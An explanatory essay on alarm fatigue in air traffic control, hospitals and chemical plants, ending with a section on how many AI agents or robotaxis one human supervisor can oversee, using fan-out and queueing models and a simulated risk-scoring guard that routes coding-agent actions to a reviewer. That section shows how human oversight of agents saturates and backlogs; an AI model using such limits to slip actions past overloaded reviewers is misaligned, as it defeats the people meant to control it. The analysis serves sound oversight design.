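Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, compared 495 of these alerts with the recorded flight paths and found that 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

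*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper by Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), reports that among five facilities, those with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. With only five facilities to compare, a small cry-wolf effect could have gone undetected.

The controllers' working conditions probably explain much of the difference from the laboratory results. They watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can check an alert at once and may already know about the conflict. Students who could check their alarms also rarely ignored them. The alerts were fairly reliable too. Even at the worst centre, 42% were true, above the 39% at which people in Getty's experiment still responded quickly. The findings are therefore not evidence that a supervisor would respond the same way with no independent view of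 the problem, or with alarms that have a PPV of 2%.

Other studies found that controllers get more alerts that need no action, but these studies provide less evidence about the cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA study, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on which alerts controllers had answered, so they could have counted a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance.

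*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system covering upper airspace in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a rate at which controllers would probably discount alerts most heavily. The other two are too few to show whether controllers still respond to true alerts. Because real conflicts are so rare, the practical way to test this is to stage them in a simulator.

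## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

A hospital nurse may get an alarm from one room while caring for a patient in another, and often has to go there to find out what is wrong, whereas air traffic controllers can check an alert against the radar screen in front of them. Habituation, discounting and overload could all slow the nurse's response, but so could a sensible decision to finish a more urgent job first.

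### Why bedside monitors sound so often

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe three kinds of alarm. A parameter alarm goes off when a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood oxygen, stays outside its limits for a few seconds. An arrhythmia alarm goes off when software detects an abnormal rhythm in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. A technical alarm reports a problem with the equipment, such as a loose electrode. The most urgent alarms sound until someone silences them, while minor ones only display a message.

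Manufacturers deliberately accept many unnecessary alarms when they choose default settings, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023). A limit that suits most patients can be badly wrong for another. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, at or above the hospital's upper limit of 130. The monitor produced about 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message, but nobody did.

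Movement and poor signals cause many other alarms. When a patient brushes their teeth, the ECG can look like a deadly heart rhythm. If the signal is weak, the software may miss heartbeats and report that the heart has stopped.

Many alarms also end within seconds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen and pulse sensors in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Even when an alarm is short, the patient may have needed help to recover. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's records did not show whether a nurse had helped, for instance by giving the baby more oxygen.

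### True alarms that need no action

The patient with the irregular heartbeat set off true alarms, because the heart rate was above the limit, but they were not actionable, because nobody needed to do anything about them. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or reverse a decline in the patient's condition (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*).

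*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video recordings from a children's hospital in Philadelphia to separate false alarms from true alarms that needed no action. The table leaves out technical alarms.

| Unit | False | True, but no action needed | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (1,014 alarms) | 24% | 63% | 13% |
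| General ward (1,431 alarms) | 61% | 38% | 1% |

In intensive care, 95% of the heart rate alarms were true but only 1% needed action. Their positive predictive value is either 95% or 1%, depending on what counts as a real problem. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how nurses will respond, since a nurse who hurries to a room and finds nothing to do gains little from knowing that the monitor measured correctly. A more accurate sensor would remove hardly any of these alarms, because nearly all of them were true.

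### Counting the alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six arrhythmias and judged 88.8% of them false. A single patient, whose ECG signal was weak in most of the leads, set off 45% of the alarms. The false alarm rate was high even without that patient. If all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

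Few of the true alarms required treatment. There were 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of them were true. One patient had 334 of the true alarms, and an implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter ones. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have been right more than 300 times for each mistake, but any of those mistakes could have been fatal.

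In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and studies in which over 80% of alarms needed no action. The 820 is not comparable with San Francisco's 187, which leaves out silent messages. With those included, the San Francisco total was about 1,250 per occupied bed per day. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues recorded an average of one alarm every 30 seconds in the emergency departments of two Swedish hospitals and one every two minutes at a smaller rural hospital.

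### Timing nurses on video

Bonafide's group studied whether earlier alarms slow nurses' responses to later ones. They filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses, using up to six cameras in each child's room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm. They included only alarms that could have signalled a critical problem and that went off when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted how many alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours that needed no action.

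| Unit | Earlier alarms needing no action | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Response time in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
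| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In the model, response times rose steadily with the number of earlier alarms, although the difference between the two groups with the most earlier alarms was not statistically significant in either unit. In the ward's raw figures, however, the median response time was shorter when there had been 80 or more earlier alarms, but a quarter of those alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

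Alarm fatigue could produce this pattern, but so could a heavy workload. A nurse held up with another patient cannot reattach a loose sensor, so one long absence might cause both the many earlier alarms and the slow responses. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was.

A second study by Bonafide's group, published in 2017, was large enough to adjust for several such factors. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video at the same hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the adjusted response times.

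| Faster when | Response time | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal arrhythmia | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min (more than two patients) |
| The nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| The child was on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family was in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

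In the later study, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. This finding deserves more weight than the 2015 result because the later study was larger and accounted for more alternative explanations. Fatigue could still build up over a longer period. Nurses became slightly slower with each hour of their shift, which Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* attributes to chronic alarm fatigue, though ordinary tiredness could have the same effect. Experienced nurses may have been slower than new ones because years of needless alarms had made them less responsive, or because they had learned which alarms could wait.

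### Fatigue or triage?

Choosing which alarms can wait is a form of triage, the ranking of patients by urgency. Both triage and fatigue can make a nurse slow to answer an alarm that turns out not to matter, so response times to those alarms cannot show which is the cause. A fatigued nurse would also be slow to answer important alarms, whereas a nurse who is good at triage would answer them quickly.

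The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses there answered actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. The hospital takes this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. But an average can hide a few dangerous delays, and only 50 alarms were actionable. Even if nurses had answered all 50 promptly, the true share of slow responses could still be as high as 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The average may also make the nurses look faster than they were, because a problem that passes before a slow nurse arrives is more likely to be recorded as needing no action, which leaves that response out of the average.

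The Philadelphia nurses' quick response to lethal arrhythmia alarms is harder to explain by fatigue. In San Francisco, 67% of the alarms for a stopped heart and 87% of those for ventricular tachycardia were false. If the Philadelphia alarms were similarly unreliable, the nurses would have answered them slowly had they considered only how often an alarm was true. They apparently also considered what would happen if nobody answered a true alarm.

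Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found similar choices in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each baby had a private room. They filmed ten babies for about 2,400 hours and recorded 5,967 critical alarms. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. (The median response time of 55 seconds covers only these prompt responses, so it says nothing about how long the other babies waited.)

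All critical alarms also went to the nurses' handheld devices. In a survey, the nurses said they checked these first, then looked at the baby's readings on another screen and considered the baby's condition before deciding whether to go. What they did on video fits this account:

- The odds of a response within 90 seconds were 47% higher for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for a ventilator problem.
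- Every additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds by 15%.
- Nurses were more responsive to unstable babies, such as those with a severe infection, and less responsive to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms often needed no action.

The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so it would often have stopped before a nurse reached the room. However, Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse responded to it, so the study cannot show whether nurses chose the right alarms to answer. The researchers cite evidence linking periods of low oxygen longer than 60 seconds with death and disability in extremely premature babies, so a wrong choice could be serious.

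In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. Ten more alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about two seconds for low-severity alarms, but less than a tenth of a second for high-severity ones. Staff seem to have kept answering urgent alarms quickly while letting the others wait, as they should in triage. But confirming an alarm may only mean silencing it, so these times do not show how soon anyone examined the patient.

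Nurses' accounts suggest that prioritizing alarms can turn into discounting them. In *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses in Taiwan. The nurses described rushing to any red alarm, even for another nurse's patient, and learning from experience when to widen a stable patient's alarm limits. In the Chinese interviews by Liu and colleagues, one nurse manager admitted sometimes giving alarms less attention because they so rarely led to harm. Harm will be rare if staff are careful, so its rarity is a poor reason to become less careful.

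Nurses also need information to triage alarms. The messages sent to their phones in the 2015 study gave only a room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse down the corridor could not tell a stopped heart from a loose sensor. Staff also miss some alarms without choosing to ignore them. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that no one on the unit could remember hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

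Most slow responses to bedside alarms probably reflect triage, since response times depend strongly on the type of alarm and the patient's condition. This is only moderately reassuring, because safety depends on how often nurses miss the few alarms that matter, and these studies include too few of those alarms to estimate how often that happens. Questionnaires are also inconclusive. If more exposure to alarms caused more fatigue, nurses who work more days should report more of it, but *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference among 70 German nurses. However, the sample was small, and nurses who find alarms exhausting may choose to work fewer days.

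### What the death counts leave out

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about alarms in April 2013. It had received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, according to a summary by ECRI (2013), a non-profit patient safety organisation. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and 5 needed additional care or a longer stay.

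The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in these events, but fatigue does not explain the cases in which no alarm sounded. The alert lists 36 reports in which staff had inappropriately turned off an alarm signal, 30 in which the alarm system was missing or inadequate, 25 in which the alarm was not audible everywhere and 21 in which the settings were wrong. An event could have several causes.

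The total is almost certainly too low. Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the American Medical Association cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of serious events reach the commission. Someone also has to connect the death with the alarm, which is difficult when the patient was already gravely ill. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) mentions more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration database, seven times as many as in the commission's own.

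Dividing the 80 deaths by 2% to get an estimate of 4,000 would be unsound, because hospitals may be more likely to report a death than a lesser injury, and nobody knows whether they report alarm-related events at the same rate as others. The reports show that missed alarms can kill, but the commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency or trends from its data.

### Reducing the number of alarms

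One way hospitals can reduce alarms is to widen the limits so that small deviations don't trigger them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review, describes an American project in which changing the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% reduced non-actionable alarms by 43%, reportedly without harming patients. The risk is that wider limits will delay the alarm for a patient who is slowly getting worse.

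An alarm delay makes the monitor wait before sounding, in case the reading recovers. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that a 15-second delay on oxygen alarms removes about half of them, and a 19-second delay about 70%. A 15-second delay adds little to the response time on a ward where nurses take ten minutes to arrive, but it uses a quarter of the time available to help a premature baby who may be at risk after a minute of low oxygen.

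Fresh electrodes avoid this trade-off, because a better signal prevents false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. Yousefinya and colleagues describe a project in which nurses replaced ECG electrodes every day. Total alarms per bed fell by 47% in one unit and 44% in another, while the number of critical alarms did not change.

Yousefinya and colleagues trained 60 Iranian intensive care nurses to prepare skin for electrodes, adjust alarm limits and set delays. False alarms fell by 54%, from 552 in 100 hours of observation before the training to 255 in 100 hours after it. The share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%, as discounting would predict when more alarms are true. But the nurses had just attended workshops on the dangers of ignoring alarms, which could have made them more responsive anyway. True alarms also rose, from 141 to 262. Better electrodes would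 not make patients sicker, so the patients or their settings probably differed between the two periods, and some of the improvement may not be due to the training.

Hospitals can also reduce alarms by monitoring fewer patients. How much this helps depends on which patients they stop monitoring, because some set off far more alarms than others. In the 2015 video study, the number of alarms per session ranged from 10 to 1,430, with a median of 75. Taking several stable patients off monitors might therefore prevent fewer alarms than adjusting the settings for one patient with frequent alarms.

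### Do patients do better?

Most studies of these remedies count alarms before and after a change, or ask nurses how they feel. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a reminder tool in a controlled study of 115 nurses. It measured how well the nurses managed alarms and how fatigued they were, but not patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found improvements in some measures of noise and alarms, but little direct evidence on how well staff watched over patients or whether the improvements lasted. Klopfenstein and colleagues add that nobody knows whether reducing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

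A randomised trial did measure harm to patients, though for a different kind of alarm. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) studied alarms that alert staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. On wards that used many of these alarms, reducing their use was non-inferior to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls was within a margin set in advance. The trial could not establish whether removing the alarms completely was also safe. It is good evidence that some hospital alarms are unnecessary, but patients were no safer with fewer alarms, and the result may not apply to heart monitors.

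As of late 2026, the evidence shows that hospitals can greatly reduce the number of alarms, but it doesn't show that patients do better as a result. One reason is that proving a benefit would take a very large trial. In the San Francisco units, 3.7% of patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If fewer alarms prevented a fifth of these arrests, a trial would need about 9,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling that many would take more than three years of admissions to all five units. The trial would need even more patients if it assigned whole units to each group, which would be hard to avoid because nurses hear the alarms of every patient nearby. Measuring how quickly nurses answer actionable alarms would take fewer patients, but in the 2017 video study such an alarm occurred only about once every 11 hours of recording.

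## How many alarms and agents one person can handle

In the San Francisco intensive care units that Drew and colleagues studied, a nurse with two patients would have heard about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes. That rate would exceed the industry's target for a chemical plant operator. Refineries and chemical plants have such targets partly because of a 1994 explosion in Wales.

### The Milford Haven explosion

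On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven. Staff shut down most of the process units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil down into petrol and gases. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

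The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the sequence of events in its 1997 report, *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A valve that should have drained liquid from one of the cracker's columns was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and eventually reached the flare system, which burns off surplus gas. The liquid overfilled a drum there, and the drum's outlet pipe broke.

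In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had divided the alarms between them, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act on it. Too many alarms were high priority, so the priorities did little to show which ones mattered. None of the operators' screens gave an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was entering the column and not leaving.

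HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. It also recommended that the plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. Fewer alarms might not have been enough at Milford Haven, because staff spent hours trying to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down. They could have done so without knowing the cause, just as Knight Capital's technologists could have stopped their system.

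### Limits for alarm rates

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems, known as EEMUA 191, in 1999. The current edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation published a standard with similar numbers, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits for one operator.

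| Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA 191 (1999) | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, on average | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| After something goes wrong | Under 10 is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 in any ten minutes |

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), drawing on both documents, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

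Plants usually report how well they meet these limits as monthly figures. In a table of typical targets reprinted by Emerson, which sells control systems, the target is less than 1% of the time in flood, with action needed above 5%. One percent of a month is about seven hours. The last 10.7 minutes at Milford Haven were only 0.02% of a month, and the 275 alarms in that time would raise a monthly average by only 0.06 per ten minutes. A plant could therefore meet its targets for both flood time and average alarm rate and still overwhelm its operators when they are most needed. An assessor should ask for the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes as well as the average.

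### Where the limits came from

David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* that EEMUA had based its alarm-rate limits mostly on consensus estimates, and that ISA-18.2 had essentially reused them. According to Honeywell (2009), some experienced engineers thought neither of EEMUA's main targets was realistic.

Strobhar's research consortium, the Center for Operator Performance, paid Louisiana State University to test how many alarms operators could handle on a simulated pipeline. In the first study, more than 30 students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded equally quickly at every rate up to ten, but significantly more slowly at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop in performance between 10 and 20 severe. A 2015 version of the study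 with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the usual threshold for an alarm flood.

In the second study, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so they fell behind and a backlog began to form. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) found that response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

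These experiments suggest that ten alarms in ten minutes is a cautious limit, but only for someone with nothing else to do. To find the upper limit, the researchers removed the operators' other duties, such as adjusting the process and talking to colleagues. An operator in a real emergency also has to do those things, and may need far longer than 26 seconds to understand an unfamiliar fault.

The professionals and the students performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. An operator's performance on a quiet day is therefore a poor predictor of how they would cope in an emergency. Under heavy load, the professionals kept up with medium- and high-priority alarms by spending less time on the others. This only works if the alarms have the right priorities, which they did not at Milford Haven.

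### How many alarms operators actually get

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, measured alarm rates at 37 operators' consoles. According to Chemical Processing, the average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median was 1.77. More than half of the consoles therefore missed EEMUA's goal of less than one, although many were within the range EEMUA calls manageable. An HSE study found a higher average of five alarms per ten minutes, and the monthly peaks averaged 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes for 95% of its consoles.

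Control Global's *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2* reports that some of the consortium's plants missed the targets by a factor of ten or more, but that others showed the average rates were achievable. Companies that join a group to improve their alarms are probably better than most at managing them. The figures are also some 20 years old, so they are a poor guide to plants today. Lloyd's Register (2024), which sets technical standards for ships, began studying alarms at sea after seeing evidence that crews also struggled with their number and frequency.

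Operators can ignore alarms even when the average rate is moderate. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to the oil and gas safety group HPOG, the control room normally got 300 to 400 alarms a day, and operators routinely ignored them. That averages 2.1 to 2.8 alarms per ten minutes, close to the ISA-18.2 target. During one incident, they got 8,500 alarms at about 12 a minute. At that rate, 8,500 alarms would take almost 12 hours.

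### Alarm rationalisation

On old control panels, every alarm needed its own wiring and space on the board, which gave engineers a reason to leave out the unimportant ones. Computerised control made new alarms almost free, and many plants added thousands. In alarm rationalisation, engineers and operators go through the alarms one at a time and record what causes each one, what the operator should do about it and how long the operator has. They remove any alarm that requires no action from the operator. According to ABB, another control system manufacturer, the principle in EEMUA 191 is that no alarm should exist without a predefined response.

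HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that operators must have enough time to carry out their response to an alarm before the situation gets worse. Suppose a tank overflows at 100%, and its level rises by one percentage point a minute. If the operator may need five minutes to get to the alarm and understand it, and a colleague then needs ten minutes to walk to the valve and close it, the alarm must go off at 85% or lower. If the level rose by five points a minute, the alarm would have to go off at 25% or lower, when nothing is wrong. No alarm setting would work for that tank, so it would need an automatic cut-off.

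The team then gives each alarm a priority, based on how serious the consequences are and how little time there is to respond. EEMUA and ISA suggest making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

Reviewing alarms individually reduces the everyday alarm rate more reliably than it prevents alarm floods. When a pump fails, it may set off separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and low level. Each is useful when it occurs alone, but together they repeat what the pump alarm already shows. Engineers can program the system to suppress them while the pump alarm is active, but operators may then miss a low level that has a different cause, such as a leak.

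This is one reason some researchers doubt that reducing alarms works as well as its supporters expect. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and found disappointing results, apparently because operators lost useful information. In their own experiment, alarms appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and people had to detect the 2%, 6% or 10% that were relevant. The number of relevant alarms they detected was affected by how quickly alarms appeared, but not by the share that were relevant.

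This differs from the chemical plant experiments because the students there lost points or time by answering false alarms, so they ignored unreliable ones. People whose only task is to pick out the relevant alarms cannot save effort by ignoring unreliable ones, and mainly need enough time to read each alarm. During a flood of alarms, spreading them out and ranking them may therefore help more than raising the share that are true, though raising that share may help more on a quiet day.

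### Fan-out

Someone who supervises several robots or AI agents has a similar problem, but must also switch between separate tasks. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can run, which they called fan-out. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it going again:

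fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 10.5 minutes before it needs an answer, and the answer takes the supervisor 1.5 minutes. While one agent works, the supervisor can help seven others (10.5 / 1.5), so the fan-out is eight.

This is a best case, because it requires the agents to take turns perfectly. In reality, two may need help at the same moment. The engineers Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the missing time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of simulated drones. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, because the operator needs time to recall what this one was doing, or because the operator has lost track and has not noticed that it needs help. Their version of the formula adds these waits to the interaction time:

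fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits two minutes on average, the fan-out falls from eight to four.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could handle by up to 67%. Most of that waiting came from operators losing track of what was happening. The prediction fell by 36% even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected. These percentages come from identical, independent drones in one simulator, so they aren't a sound basis for deciding how many coding agents a developer can run. An agent's request may also take more work to understand than a drone's, because the supervisor has to remember which project it belongs to and what the agent has already tried.

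### When several agents ask at once

How long an agent waits for help depends on how many other agents there are. A simple queueing model predicts this wait, but neither formula does. Suppose six agents each ask for help once every 12 minutes on average, at random times, and the supervisor answers in order of arrival. Answers take 1.5 minutes on average, though most are shorter and a few are much longer.

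1. Together the agents make 6/12 = 0.5 requests a minute.
2. Each takes 1.5 minutes, so the supervisor is busy 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the time.
3. If *b* is the share of time the supervisor is busy and *s* the average time an answer takes, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is *bs*/(1 − *b*). Here it is 0.75 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 4.5 minutes.

A seventh agent adds only a sixth more work, but the wait more than doubles, to 10.5 minutes. The supervisor's spare time falls from 25% to 12.5%, leaving less time to clear the backlog after several requests arrive together.

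| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over ten minutes | Average wait if agents pause after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 min | 2% | 0.7 min |
| 5 | 62.5% | 2.5 min | 5% | 1.0 min |
| 6 | 75% | 4.5 min | 14% | 1.5 min |
| 7 | 87.5% | 10.5 min | 38% | 2.0 min |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all | 2.6 min |

Eight agents, the number that the original fan-out formula allows, is exactly where the queue stops being manageable.

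The last column shows how much waiting times depend on what an agent does while it waits. In the other columns, the agent carries on with other work and may ask again before getting its first answer. In the last column, it stops until the supervisor answers, so it cannot add to the queue and the waits stay short. This leaves agents idle, but a company might accept that when the alternative is a supervisor who never catches up.

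A slow response to an approval prompt mostly delays the work. But if the requests are warnings of harm that will happen within ten minutes, a supervisor with six agents gets to 14% of them too late even to start responding. Putting urgent requests first would help, provided the agents can tell which ones are urgent.

The model's assumption that requests are independent is optimistic. If a shared server fails and all six agents send requests at the same moment, the last one waits 7.5 minutes on average, even if the supervisor was free, because five others come first. Alarm floods in a plant have the same cause. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues raise a related concern about AI agents that interact with each other in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), where they list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to guard against.

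### Remote helpers for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already have people who answer requests from many cars. When a driverless car's software has low confidence in its reading of a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote helper, who might confirm what the cameras show or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving the car and can use or reject the advice.

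Waymo (2026) reported about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per helper, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. The company treats its actual ratio as confidential. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo, how often their helpers step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

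Waymo's other figures do put an upper limit on the time helpers can spend on each trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars make about 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the helpers were always busy, they could spend only about 1.8 minutes on each trip on average. That is too little for continuous remote supervision, but enough time for a request or two on every trip.

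In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that the average time from a request to the helper's advice is "a matter of seconds", and that the car usually resolves the question by itself before anyone answers. It gives no figure for the slowest responses. One person can serve 43 vehicles this quickly, when seven agents were too many in the example above, probably in part because Waymo's requests are rarer and quicker to answer. Sharing the work also makes a large difference. If ten supervisors answered requests from 60 agents as a group, each would still be busy 75% of the time, but the average wait would fall from 4.5 minutes to about 11 seconds, because one of the ten is usually free. This works only if any helper can answer any request. A helper who doesn't know an agent's task can still say whether a road is closed, but may not know whether the agent should delete a particular folder.

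A shared pool of operators does not prevent backlogs when all the vehicles need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city, and many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing junctions. Waymo later acknowledged that the spike in requests created a backlog and that delayed answers contributed to congestion.

The other letters describe ways to prevent overload or make it less dangerous. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or makes fewer robotaxis available. In the queueing example, the second option would mean switching off the seventh agent. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe even if no helper answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work less than eight hours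 and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, which fits the evidence on vigilance better.

Markey's office puts more weight on latency, the delay in sending data between the car and the helper. The companies that gave averages reported 80 to 300 milliseconds one way. The office cites research in which 300 milliseconds of latency could make remote driving dangerous. However, most of these helpers cannot drive the cars (Tesla's can, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort). For the rest, a delay this short matters much less than the seconds a person takes to look at the scene and decide.

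A quick answer can also be wrong. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car sent a helper the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", School Bus Fleet reports. The car relied on the helper's wrong answer and passed the bus while its stop sign was out, according to NTSB findings that Markey's office cites. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one did not. The car had sent the question because it could not identify the signals with confidence, so it also had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

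### When more review makes things worse

The queueing model assumes the supervisor answers the hundredth request as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens if this is not true. A program called a guard scores each of a coding agent's proposed actions for risk, from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

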